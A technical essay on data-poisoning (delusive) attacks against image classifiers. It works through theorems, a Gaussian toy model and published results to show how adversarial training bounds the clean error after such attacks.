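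Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the lemma for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. They assume without proof that one can choose the worst points measurably. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) proves this for a continuous loss and classifier, and Pydi and Jog prove it for two-class problems with a loss of 0 or 1. The table compares the conditions.

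| Source | Condition on the loss, as a function of the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | continuous, or takes finitely many values | equality |
| Pydi and Jog | upper semi-analytic (includes every Borel measurable loss) | equality |
| Pydi and Jog | upper semi-continuous | equality, and some distribution attains the maximum |

These conditions exclude little that matters for image classifiers. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, so a worst one always exists and every set of them is measurable. If the search also allows pixel values between whole numbers, the usual training losses of a neural network still vary continuously with its input, so a worst point still exists. The loss that counts errors jumps at the boundary between two classes, but it is always 0 or 1 for a single image, so it also has a worst point.

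### A looser bound from the average distance

Other distances between distributions would also give a bound. The 1-Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how far a transport plan moves the points on average. An average is never larger than the maximum, so every distribution within ε of D̂ in the infinity-Wasserstein distance is also within ε in the 1-Wasserstein distance. Khim and Loh conclude that the worst risk over this larger set of distributions is at least as high as the adversarial risk. This worst risk therefore also bounds the clean risk, but sometimes very loosely.

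Suppose every example has the input x = 3 and the label +1, and the model's score is x itself. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x), is zero for scores of at least 1 and grows linearly as the score falls below 1. If no point may move by more than 0.5, the score stays at 2.5 or above and the worst-case loss is 0. But if only the average movement must stay within 0.5, an adversary can move 1% of the points by 50, to x = −47, where the loss is 48. The average loss is then 0.48.

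Moving a smaller share further brings the average loss closer to 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for convex losses that change by at most L per unit of distance, the worst risk within an average distance r is the ordinary risk plus r·L, which here is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A delusive attacker with a budget of 0.5 per input could not have moved a point from −47 to 3, so a defender who minimised this larger risk would be guarding against clean distributions that she can rule out.

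### What the defender should minimise

Tao and colleagues present adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on clean risk. That alone would be weak support for it, because a quantity can have many upper bounds and some are useless. A stronger justification follows from their theorem, although they do not state it in this form. Suppose that the defender knows D̂ and the budget ε, and nothing else. Because the distance is symmetric, the clean distribution could be any D′ within ε of D̂. If she wants the classifier whose clean risk is lowest in the worst of these cases, she should solve

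minimise over f: max of R(f, D′) over all D′ with W∞(D̂, D′) ≤ ε

By the lemma, the maximum is R_adv(f, D̂), so the problem is the same as minimising adversarial risk on the perturbed data with a matched budget, which is the aim of adversarial training. This step needs the equality because if adversarial risk were only an upper bound on the worst case, the classifier that minimises it might not have the lowest worst-case clean risk.

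A small example shows which classifier to choose under this criterion. Half the clean examples have the label +1 and the input 0.2, and the other half have the label −1 and the input −0.2. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker moves the positive examples to −0.1 and the negative ones to 0.1. The defender sees positives on the left and negatives on the right, but she can't tell whether the attacker has swapped them or changed nothing. The table shows how three classifiers would do in each case, and their adversarial risk on the data she has.

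| Classifier | Clean risk if the attacker swapped the classes | Clean risk if he changed nothing | Adversarial risk on D̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive above 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive below 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always positive | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Standard training would choose "positive below 0", which fits the perturbed data perfectly but misclassifies every clean example. Minimising adversarial risk leads to a classifier that ignores the input and is right half the time. No classifier can have an adversarial risk below 50% here, because perturbations can move examples of either class to 0, and whatever label f gives that point is wrong for one of the classes.

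Pydi and Jog prove a general result behind this by treating two-class problems as a game. One player picks the classifier, and the other, the adversary, picks a distribution for each class within ε of the original. In ordinary Euclidean space the game has an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then the Bayes error for the adversary's pair of distributions, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on them. In the example, the adversary moves both classes to 0, where they are indistinguishable and the Bayes error is 50%.

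Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious, because a defender usually knows more than D̂ and ε. She may know, for instance, that clean photos of frogs do not all share the same faint pattern. This knowledge makes many distributions within the budget implausible, and a method that used it might do better than one that guards against all of them.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker found the perturbations, so it covers random patterns, the output of a five-day optimisation, and attacks that nobody has invented yet. The attacker may change any number of images, since an unchanged image counts as a perturbed copy at distance zero. The classifier can have any architecture and any training history. Because the inequality holds for all classifiers at once, the defender may examine the perturbed distribution before choosing one.

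The bound assumes that every change stays within the attacker's budget and that the defender's budget is at least as large. If the defender's budget is smaller, the clean image may lie outside the region the defender searches, and the bound can fail. Both budgets must also use the same distance metric. Any metric works, but a guarantee for changes of up to 8 in each colour value does not automatically cover an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically.

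The bound also assumes correct labels. If the attacker changes the labels of a fraction κ of the examples, the inequality in the pairing proof can fail only for those pairs, and each adds at most one error. The clean error rate is then at most R_adv(f, D̂) + κ, so 1% of wrong labels weakens the guarantee by at most one percentage point.

Finally, D and D̂ are whole distributions, but a real defender has only a finite sample from D̂ and must estimate her adversarial risk from it. The loss may also differ from the error rate. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network picks a wrong class, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so with logarithms to base 2 the loss is at least 1. The average cross-entropy is therefore never lower than the error rate, and any upper bound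 on it is also an upper bound on the error rate.

The theorem limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the accuracy that the same network would have reached with clean training data. If the adversarial risk on D̂, measured as an error rate, is 40%, the theorem guarantees a clean accuracy of at least 60%, even if training on the original images would have given 95%. The inequality also holds for useless models. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" has a clean risk and an adversarial risk of 90%. The guarantee is useful only if some classifier has a low adversarial risk on the perturbed data and training can find it.

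## How does the defence work in a model that can be solved by hand?

The theorem bounds a classifier's clean error, but it doesn't show which features adversarial training relies on or how much accuracy the training recovers. Tao and colleagues answered both questions for an artificial problem with two classes and normally distributed features. The best classifiers for this problem have exact formulas, so a reader can check every accuracy with a calculator.

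### One strong feature and many weak ones

The labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and each input has d + 1 features. Every feature varies independently around its mean with variance σ². For positive examples, the means are

μ = (1, η, …, η)

and for negative examples they are −μ. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 2η, and η is less than 1/3. The first feature is robust, because a change of 2η can lower its mean only from 1 to 1 − 2η, which is still above zero. The other d features are non-robust, because the same change can take their means from η to −η.

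Tao and colleagues plotted their results for σ = 1 and η = 0.01. With these values, the sign of the robust feature predicts the label 84.1% of the time, and the sign of a single non-robust feature predicts it 50.4% of the time. But many non-robust features together can predict the label as well as the robust feature does. The sum of 10,000 of them has a mean of 100 for positive examples and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The mean is one standard deviation above zero, as it is for the robust feature, so the sign of the sum is also right 84.1% of the time.

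A linear classifier combines all this evidence by multiplying each feature by a weight and predicting the sign of the total, w·x. For positive examples, the total has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Negative examples are the mirror image. Therefore

clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t. Doubling all the weights changes nothing, so only the direction of w matters. The accuracy is highest when w points in the same direction as μ, which gives w·μ/‖w‖ = √(1 + dη²). With 10,000 non-robust features, dη² = 1 and the accuracy is Φ(1.414) = 92.1%. No other classifier, linear or not, does better on these data.

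### Reversing or inflating the weak features

Tao and colleagues analyse two attacks that leave the robust feature unchanged and shift the non-robust features in opposite directions. The reversing attack, which resembles adversarial perturbations of images, subtracts 2η from each non-robust feature in positive examples and adds 2η in negative examples. The positive-class means become (1, −η, …, −η), so every non-robust feature now points slightly towards the wrong class. The inflating attack, which resembles hypocritical perturbations, pushes the non-robust features further towards the correct class, so the positive-class means become (1, 3η, …, 3η).

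Both attacks stay within the budget because they move no feature by more than 2η. In the example, 2η is 0.02, or 2% of a feature's standard deviation, so an altered input looks much like an unaltered one.

The model treats standard training as finding the best classifier for the perturbed distribution, and the weights of that classifier equal the perturbed means. To get its clean accuracy, put those weights into the formula above along with the original μ:

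after reversing: Φ( (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) )

after inflating: Φ( (1 + 3dη²) / (σ√(1 + 9dη²)) )

With 10,000 non-robust features, the reversing attack lowers clean accuracy to exactly 50%, because on clean data the robust feature adds 1 to the total on average and the non-robust features, which now have negative weights, together subtract 1. Under the inflating attack, clean accuracy is Φ(4/√10) = 89.7%. The model trained on that data still gives every feature a weight with the correct sign, but its weights on the non-robust features are three times too large, so their noise affects its predictions too much.

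Tao and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for every η above zero (their Theorem 2). Clean data always give the lowest clean risk, the inflating attack a higher one, and the reversing attack the highest. The proof compares the fractions inside Φ. Write t for dη² and leave out σ, which divides all of them. Clean data do better than inflated data if

√(1 + t) > (1 + 3t) / √(1 + 9t)

Multiplying both sides by √(1 + 9t) and squaring gives 1 + 10t + 9t² on the left and 1 + 6t + 9t² on the right, so the right side is smaller by 4t. A similar calculation shows that inflating does less damage than reversing. If t is less than 1, the square for the inflating attack is larger by 32t². If t is 1 or more, the fraction for the reversing attack is zero or negative, while the fraction for the inflating attack is positive.

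The reversing attack does steadily more damage as non-robust features are added. With 40,000 of them, the victim classifies only 9.0% of clean examples correctly, so inverting all its answers would give 91.0%. Under the inflating attack, the victim's clean accuracy falls to a minimum of 82.7% at about 1,100 non-robust features and then rises again, because many weak features together are informative even with the wrong weights. Around the minimum, the victim would do better to ignore the non-robust features, since the robust one alone gives 84.1%. With these values of σ and η, the inflating attack never lowers clean accuracy by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

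### Subtracting the budget from every mean

Suppose the defender trains adversarially on the perturbed data with the matched budget ε = 2η. Let m be the vector of perturbed means for the positive class. To make a positive example look negative, the adversary lowers each feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises each feature that has a negative weight by ε. This reduces the total w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial risk on the perturbed data is therefore

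R_adv = Φ( −S / (σ‖w‖) ), where S = Σ ( w_i·m_i − ε·|w_i| )

The defender wants S to be as large as possible for a given length of w. If a feature's mean m_i is within ε of zero, w_i·m_i can't exceed ε·|w_i|, so the feature can't increase S and its best weight is zero. If the mean is further from zero, a weight with the same sign as the mean adds |w_i|·(|m_i| − ε) to S, and the best weight has that sign and a size proportional to |m_i| − ε.

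Adversarial training moves each mean towards zero by ε, stopping if it reaches zero. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves this rule, known as soft-thresholding, for linear classifiers in general. It also shows that if one class is more common than the other, the cut-off between them shifts but the weights stay the same.

Applied to the two attacks, the rule gives the classifiers that Tao and colleagues derive:

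after reversing: (1, −η, …, −η) becomes (1 − 2η, 0, …, 0), which has the same direction as (1, 0, …, 0)

after inflating: (1, 3η, …, 3η) becomes (1 − 2η, η, …, η)

The table shows the clean accuracy for three values of d, with σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Training | 1,000 weak features | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on clean data | 85.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Standard, on reversed data | 80.5% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
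| Standard, on inflated data | 82.7% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Adversarial, on reversed data | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, on inflated data | 85.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% |

Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training improves clean accuracy after either attack for every η between 0 and 1/3 (their Theorem 3). After the reversing attack, standard training uses the non-robust features in the wrong direction, so adversarial training must improve accuracy by dropping them. After the inflating attack, accuracy depends on the weight of a non-robust feature relative to the robust one. The ideal ratio is η, and accuracy falls as the ratio rises above it. Standard training gives 3η, while adversarial training gives η/(1 − 2η), which lies between η and 3η when η is below 1/3, so adversarial training does better. In the example, the ideal ratio is 0.01, standard training gives 0.03, and adversarial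 training gives about 0.0102.

The defence drops the reversed features but only shrinks the inflated ones, because the defender can infer the sign of the clean mean only for the inflated ones. If she sees a mean of −η and knows that the attacker could have shifted it by up to 2η, the clean mean could be anywhere from −3η to η. She can't tell which class the feature originally favoured, so a weight of either sign could favour the wrong class. If she sees 3η, the clean mean must lie between η and 5η, so the feature favours the correct class. Soft-thresholding uses the value in the range that is closest to zero. For the inflated features, that value is η, which is the true mean. The small remaining error in the ratio comes from the robust feature, because the defender also allows for a change of 2η there that the attacker never made.

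The attacker can also mix the two directions, for example by reversing 5,000 of the 10,000 non-robust features and inflating the rest. Standard training then gives a clean accuracy of 79.3%. Adversarial training drops the reversed half and restores the inflated half to nearly its proper weight, which gives 89.0%.

The same caution lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The clean means of the non-robust features are η, which is less than the defender's budget, so adversarial training on clean data drops all of these features and achieves 84.1% accuracy instead of 92.1%. The resulting classifier is the same as after the reversing attack. The inflating attack therefore leaves this defender better off than no attack, because it raises the means of the non-robust features above her budget and she keeps them.

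### Checking the bound

The model also has exact formulas for the clean risk and the adversarial risk, which make it possible to check the theorem. The table gives both risks for 10,000 non-robust features, and the ordinary error on the perturbed data.

| Data | Training | Error on perturbed data | Adversarial risk on perturbed data | Clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Standard | 0.079 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
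| Reversed | Adversarial | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.159 |
| Inflated | Standard | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| Inflated | Adversarial | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

As the theorem requires, the adversarial risk is at least as high as the clean risk in every row. A defender who looked only at the ordinary error on reversed data would choose the standard classifier, because its error there is half that of the robust one (0.079 against 0.159), even though it is wrong three times as often on clean data. The adversarial risk ranks the two correctly and closely estimates their clean risk. With 40,000 non-robust features, the ordinary error is even more misleading. The standard classifier's error is then only 1.3% on the reversed data but 91.0% on clean data, close to its adversarial risk of 91.2%.

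The bound is this tight because the worst-case search almost exactly undoes the attack. The standard classifier for the reversed data has negative weights on the non-robust features. To fool it on a positive example, the adversary raises each of those features by 2η, which takes their means from −η back to η. The adversary also lowers the robust feature by 2η, which the attacker had left unchanged, and this explains the small gap between the last two columns. The clean examples are therefore close to the worst ones the adversary could find. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports the same effect in a deep network. The network fitted its perturbed training images almost perfectly, but it did as badly on the clean versions of those images as on clean images it had never seen.

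The bound can be very loose for other classifiers. The best classifier for clean data, with weights (1, η, …, η), has a clean risk of 0.079 but an adversarial risk of 0.923 on the reversed data. The defender has no reason to choose it, because she can't rule out that the non-robust features really do point the other way.

The reversing attack is also effective because it leaves the training problem as easy as before, with a Bayes error of 7.9% on both the reversed and the clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) proposes perturbing data to raise the Bayes error instead. In the Gaussian model this would do less damage. Within the budget, the attacker can raise the Bayes error to at most 16.4%, by moving the non-robust means to zero and the robust one to 0.98. The victim would then ignore the non-robust features and still classify 84.1% of clean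 examples correctly.

### Where the model simplifies

Tao and colleagues derive their robust classifiers only among linear ones, because adversarial risk is hard to minimise over nonlinear classifiers. This restriction does not matter for this problem. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that a linear classifier has the lowest possible adversarial risk when the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance. In their proof, the adversary shifts each class as a whole towards the other. On the reversed data, the adversary can move the two sets of means to (0.98, 0, …, 0) and (−0.98, 0, …, 0). Even the best classifier for the shifted data would be wrong 16.4% of the time. The robust linear classifier's adversarial risk is also 16.4%, so no classifier can have a lower one.

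A more serious simplification is that the defender knows the perturbed distribution exactly. In practice she must estimate the means from n examples, and with σ = 1 each estimate is typically off by 1/√n. With 10,000 examples this is 0.01, as large as η itself, so she would often get the direction of a non-robust feature wrong. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) construct a classifier from estimated means and covariances. They show that its adversarial risk exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount roughly proportional to the number of features divided by n, and that no method can do substantially better in general. A defender with 10,000 features therefore needs many more than 10,000 examples for the exact formulas to be a good approximation.

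The defender in this model also has a strong feature that the attacks don't change. The accuracy she recovers after the reversing attack depends entirely on that feature. If σ were 2 instead of 1, the feature would predict the label correctly only 69.1% of the time, and her accuracy would be the same. An example from Dan and colleagues shows why having such a feature matters. They compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary, with an error of about one in a billion. In one, a single feature carries all the information, and in the other it is spread evenly over d features. When the adversary has a budget of 6/√d, which is 0.06 for 10,000 features, a robust classifier still makes almost no mistakes on the single-feature problem, while no classifier can guarantee better than chance on the other.

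An attacker who expects adversarial training would alter the robust features. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports that perturbations must contain robust features to defeat adversarial training. Noise built with an adversarially trained network lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. A standard network supplies non-robust features, which adversarial training discards. Tao and colleagues later used a variant of the Gaussian model to study attacks on robust accuracy.

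The model predicts the order of some results on images, but not their size. In the model, adversarial perturbations do more damage than hypocritical ones, as they did to the ResNet-18 when Tao and colleagues computed them image by image. But the inflating attack lowers accuracy in the model by a few points at most, while hypocritical patterns shared across a class left the ResNet-18 little better than guessing. The likely reason is that the model's victim always makes the best use of all its features. It overweights the inflated ones but keeps using the robust one, whereas a network with a simplicity bias may stop using the picture altogether.

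Raw pixels clearly do not follow the normal distribution that the model assumes for its features, but the features inside a network may come closer. Zhu and colleagues, who rely on a similar assumption, point out that after normalisation, which rescales them, the features of modern networks often have a covariance structure like that of a normal distribution. The budget is harder to apply to a network's features because it limits the change to each pixel, so no single ε applies to all the features as it does in the model.

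## What is the worst that an attacker within the budget can do?

A delusive attack can do two kinds of harm. It can mislead a learner by keeping the classes easy to tell apart while making the rule that separates them wrong for clean data. The reversing attack in the Gaussian model works this way. An attack can also erase information by making the inputs of different classes so alike that no rule separates them. The limit on both kinds of harm depends on how well a robust classifier could do on the clean data.

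### A promise made before the attack

The theorem of Tao and colleagues bounds the clean risk by the adversarial risk on D̂, which the defender can estimate only once she has the perturbed data. Combining the theorem with the triangle inequality gives a guarantee that holds before anyone has seen the attack. This guarantee is deduced from the theorem rather than quoted from a paper.

Write R_adv(f, D; r) for the adversarial risk when inputs may move by up to r. Suppose the defender finds the classifier f̂ with the lowest R_adv(f, D̂; ε), and let g be any other classifier. Then

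R(f̂, D) ≤ R_adv(f̂, D̂; ε) ≤ R_adv(g, D̂; ε) ≤ R_adv(g, D; 2ε)

The first inequality is the theorem, and the second holds because no classifier has a lower adversarial risk on D̂ than f̂. For the third, the attacker moves a clean input x by at most ε to produce x̂. The search around x̂ goes at most ε further, so every point it reaches is within 2ε of x. A search over everything within 2ε of x therefore finds a loss at least as high.

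Since g can be any classifier, the best choice gives the tightest bound:

R(f̂, D) ≤ min over g of R_adv(g, D; 2ε)

The right-hand side does not depend on D̂, so whatever the attacker does within his budget, the clean risk of f̂ is at most the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier achieves on the clean data at twice the budget. The argument also works for a defender who considers only networks of one design, as long as g has that design too. If her training ends above the minimum, the bound rises by the same amount. She cannot calculate the bound, because she does not have the clean data D, but someone who has it can estimate the bound.

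In the Gaussian model, the bound can be computed exactly. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the attacker's budget is 0.02, and the guarantee uses a radius of twice that, 0.04. Perturbations of that size can cancel every non-robust feature of the clean data and lower the mean of the robust feature from 1 to 0.96. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then Φ(−0.96) = 16.9%, so adversarial training has a clean accuracy of at least 83.1% under every attack within the budget. Its accuracy under the reversing attack is 84.1%, and no other attack within the budget could reduce it by more than about one further percentage point.

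### How much an attacker can erase

Suppose two classes are equally common and their inputs follow the distributions p₀ and p₁. If an example of one class lies within 2ε of an example of the other, an adversary can move both to their midpoint, moving each by at most ε. The two inputs are then identical, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. To do the most damage, the adversary forms as many such pairs as possible, using each example only once.

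Optimal transport provides a way to count the pairs. Suppose that a plan for turning p₀ into p₁ pays nothing for moves of up to 2ε and 1 for each longer move. The lowest possible cost is

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = min over plans of the probability that an input moves further than 2ε

Despite the letter D, this is a number between 0 and 1, not a distribution. It is the share of examples left without a partner in the best pairing. The remaining share, 1 − D_ε, forms pairs, and a classifier gets at least half of those examples wrong. The lowest possible adversarial risk is exactly this half:

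min over f of R_adv(f, D; ε) = (1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)) / 2

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this equation, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of a closely related version. The pairing argument shows only that no classifier can do better, so a full proof must also show that some classifier does this well. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for finite datasets, the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical theorem about matchings. It equates the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no examples with the smallest number of examples that a classifier must give up to remove every conflict.

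For example, let ε = 1, with positive examples at 1, 6 and 10 and negative ones at 0, 3 and 15. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and lie at most 2 apart. The only conflicts are between the positive example at 1 and the negative ones at 0 and 3. Both involve the same positive example, so only one pair can form. That leaves four of the six examples without a partner, so D_ε = 2/3 and the lowest adversarial risk is 1/6. A classifier achieves this by answering correctly everywhere within a distance of 1 from every example except the one at 1.

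With a budget of zero, D_ε is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the Bayes error. With a large enough budget, every example can be paired with one from the other class, and the risk reaches 1/2, which is no better than guessing. Pydi and Jog prove that the risk reaches 1/2 exactly when W∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε. Here W∞ compares the inputs of the two classes and ignores their labels.

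The formula describes a test-time adversary, who moves the inputs after seeing the classifier. A delusive attacker has to move first, and the learner then responds to the perturbed data. The equilibrium that Pydi and Jog found for two-class problems in their 2022 paper implies that the order makes no difference to the result, a fact known as a minimax theorem:

max over D̂ of min over f of R(f, D̂) = min over f of max over D̂ of R(f, D̂)

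where D̂ ranges over all distributions with W∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε. The left side is the highest Bayes error that an attacker can create. The right side is the lowest adversarial risk on the clean data. The attacker can therefore raise the Bayes error to (1 − D_ε)/2 and no higher.

One direction of this theorem is easy to prove and holds for any number of classes. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on D has an error of at most that risk on any distribution within ε of D, so the Bayes error there cannot be higher. So if some classifier is robust on the clean data, no attack within the same budget can make the perturbed data hard to classify. The other direction requires an attack that reaches this limit. Pydi and Jog show that D_ε is the smallest total variation distance between any distribution within ε of p₀ and any within ε of p₁, and that some pair of distributions attains it. Their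 proof requires any two inputs to have a midpoint, so that paired examples can be moved to the same point.

The limit on erasing uses the radius ε, while the guarantee for a misled defender uses 2ε. For two classes, this guarantee is a clean risk of at most (1 − D_2ε)/2. The attacker can always make the defender's own guarantee this weak. To do so, he pairs up examples within 4ε of each other and moves each a quarter of the way towards its partner. The defender's search can then move both examples another quarter of the way, to the same point, so no classifier has an adversarial risk on D̂ below (1 − D_2ε)/2, though its clean risk may be lower.

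### One point per class

In the simplest case, all negative examples are at −1 and all positive examples are at +1. The attacker can shift both classes inwards until they are 2 − 2ε apart. The table shows the most the attacker can achieve.

| Attacker's budget | Smallest distance between the classes | Highest Bayes error on D̂ | Defender's guarantee: clean risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | more than 1 | 0 | 0 |
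| From 1/2 to just below 1 | between 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can move the classes to −0.6 and 0.6. The defender then searches the inputs from −1 to −0.2 for the negative class and from 0.2 to 1 for the positive class. These ranges don't overlap, so some classifiers have an adversarial risk of zero. By the theorem, these classifiers also classify the clean data correctly. The same holds for every attack with a budget below 1/2, so adversarial training cannot fail against these attacks if it finds the minimum adversarial risk.

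With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move the classes to −0.4 and 0.4. They are still easy to separate, but the search now covers −1 to 0.2 for one class and −0.2 to 1 for the other. Because these ranges overlap, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. Several classifiers reach that minimum, and adversarial training does not distinguish between them, although their accuracy on clean data differs widely. For example, "positive above 0.3" makes no errors on clean data, while "always positive" is wrong half the time.

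It even rejects the most natural rule, "positive above 0", because that rule's adversarial risk is 100%, although it classifies both the perturbed and the clean data correctly. A defender who ignored the threat and put the boundary halfway between the two perturbed points would classify the clean data correctly under any attack with a budget below 1, since the attack cannot move the halfway point by more than the budget. This works because she assumes the classes have kept their order, but with a budget of 0.6, the perturbed data could also have come from clean negatives at 0.2 and clean positives at −0.2.

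Once the budget reaches 1, the attacker can move both classes to 0. The attacker could produce the same perturbed data if the classes were swapped, with the clean positives at −1 and the clean negatives at +1. Any classifier that is right about an input in one case is wrong about it in the other, so its clean risks in the two cases add up to 1. Therefore, no method of training on these data alone can guarantee a clean risk below 1/2.

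### The limits for real images

For a finite dataset, a computer can find D_ε by matching. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, and marked the pairs that were at most 2ε apart. A standard algorithm then found the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. They used classes 3 and 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. Pydi and Jog did the same for classes 3 and 5, cats and dogs, and both groups report similar results for other pairs of classes.

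Under the ℓ∞ distance, the classes were very far apart. For cats and horses, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the lowest possible adversarial risk stays at zero until the budget reaches about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 51/255. For cats and dogs, Pydi and Jog report that it is zero for budgets as high as 40/255. On the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset, it was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can make any two images identical by turning every pixel mid-grey.

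The usual delusive attack has a budget of 8/255, one fifth of the 40/255 at which cats and dogs were still separable. An attack of that size can mislead a learner, but it cannot merge any cat in this training set with any dog. The radius of 16/255 in the defender's promise is also well below 40/255, so if she truly minimised adversarial risk on the perturbed images, over all possible classifiers, she would classify every clean training image of these two classes correctly.

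This conclusion applies to the images in the dataset, not to all possible photos of cats and dogs. The gaps between images are large partly because there are only a few thousand images, and a classifier can exploit the gaps by memorising each one. Pydi and Jog warn that the risk for the true distributions may not be zero at large budgets. To get limits for a less sparse distribution, they replaced each image with normally distributed noise around it. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the lower bound on the risk was zero for the original CIFAR-10 images. It rose to 0.25 when the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. That is a lot of noise, so 0.25 is a limit for the noisy data, not an estimate for ordinary photos.

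Networks may also be unable to learn the optimal classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on cats and horses with the ℓ2 distance, and training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5, although making the two classes indistinguishable would require a much larger budget. The matching limit therefore shows what an attacker cannot do to the data, but it does not predict how well a real defender's classifier will perform.

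With more than two classes, the lowest possible loss depends on overlaps among larger groups of examples as well as pairs. Suppose there are three examples, one from each class, and an adversary can move each one anywhere within a disc around it. If each pair of discs overlaps but no point lies in all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes in each overlap can be right about each example half the time. If all three discs share a point, the adversary can move every example there. The classifier's probabilities for the three classes add up to 1 at that point, so its average accuracy is at most 1/3. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) records all such overlaps in a "conflict hypergraph", in which one edge can join several examples. A linear program then finds the lowest possible loss and a classifier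 that achieves it. The exact program can become too large to solve, because the number of possible groups of examples grows quickly.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, describe the same problem from the attacker's side. If each class is a heap of sand whose height at each input is proportional to how often the class produces that input, the best classifier chooses the tallest heap at every input. Its accuracy is the total volume under the heaps' combined outline. The attacker shifts the heaps, within the budget, to make that volume as small as possible. This extends to multiple classes the two-class interpretation of the limit as the largest Bayes error an attacker can create.

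Their main contribution extends the limits from the error rate to other losses, including the cross-entropy. A limit on the error rate also limits the cross-entropy, but often loosely. They computed both for four MNIST digits (1, 4, 7 and 9), with 50 images of each. To keep the problem small, they counted only conflicts between two classes, or among at most three. This always gives a valid lower bound, and at small budgets including the three-class conflicts made little difference.

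### Attacks that aim to raise the Bayes error

Most delusive attacks mislead the learner, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to erase the information it would learn from. They estimate a dataset's Bayes error and then perturb the images to maximize that estimate.

The estimate uses the labels of similar images. For each image x_i and class c, it takes a weighted vote among all the other images:

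p̂(c | x_i) = (total weight of the images in class c) / (total weight of all the images)

An image has more weight the more closely it resembles x_i. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues measure resemblance by comparing the features that a ResNet-18 computes from the two images. The estimated Bayes error is then

β̂ = 1 − average over i of the largest p̂(c | x_i)

An image x_i adds almost nothing to the estimate of the Bayes error if the images most like it all have the same label, and one half if they are evenly split between two classes. On a simple one-dimensional problem with a known Bayes error of 0.1427, the estimate was 0.1426. The attacker raises the estimate by following its gradient with respect to every image and clipping each change to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this increased the estimate from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

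A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached a clean accuracy of 28.12%, compared with 95.12% after training on the originals. The attack also transferred to other networks, with accuracies between 18.14% for VGG-19 and 30.54% for MobileNet v2. Several older attacks do more damage when the whole training set is perturbed. The new method stands out when half the training set stays clean:

| Training data | Clean accuracy |
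|---|---|
| Clean half only | 91.16% |
| Clean half and half with the noise of Huang and colleagues | 92.51% |
| Clean half and half with the noise of Zhang and colleagues | 69.68% |

Adding images with the older noise slightly raises the victim's accuracy, whereas adding images with the new perturbations lowers it by more than 21 percentage points. The victim could avoid this loss by leaving out the perturbed half, but only if she knew which images were in it. The results probably differ because the older noise adds a pattern that clean images lack, so the network can learn the pattern from the perturbed half and the pictures from the clean half. The new perturbations give images features that resemble those of other classes, so they may act like mislabelled examples and contradict what the network learns from the clean half.

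The word "provably" in the title refers to a narrow guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimate β̂ never ends up lower than it started, and they show that it approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images n grows. The bound on its error has two terms, one proportional to σ² and the other to 1/√(n·σ^d), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood that votes and d is the number of features. Halving σ cuts the first term to a quarter, but keeping the second term constant then takes 2^d times as many images, which is about a million times as many for 20 features.

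The estimate of 0.2453 more likely reflects overlap between the classes in the features of one ResNet-18 than a loss of information in the pixels. The matching results show that no attacker can merge cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255, so a classifier can still separate them perfectly from the pixels. Another network, or the same one trained differently, may compute features that keep the classes apart.

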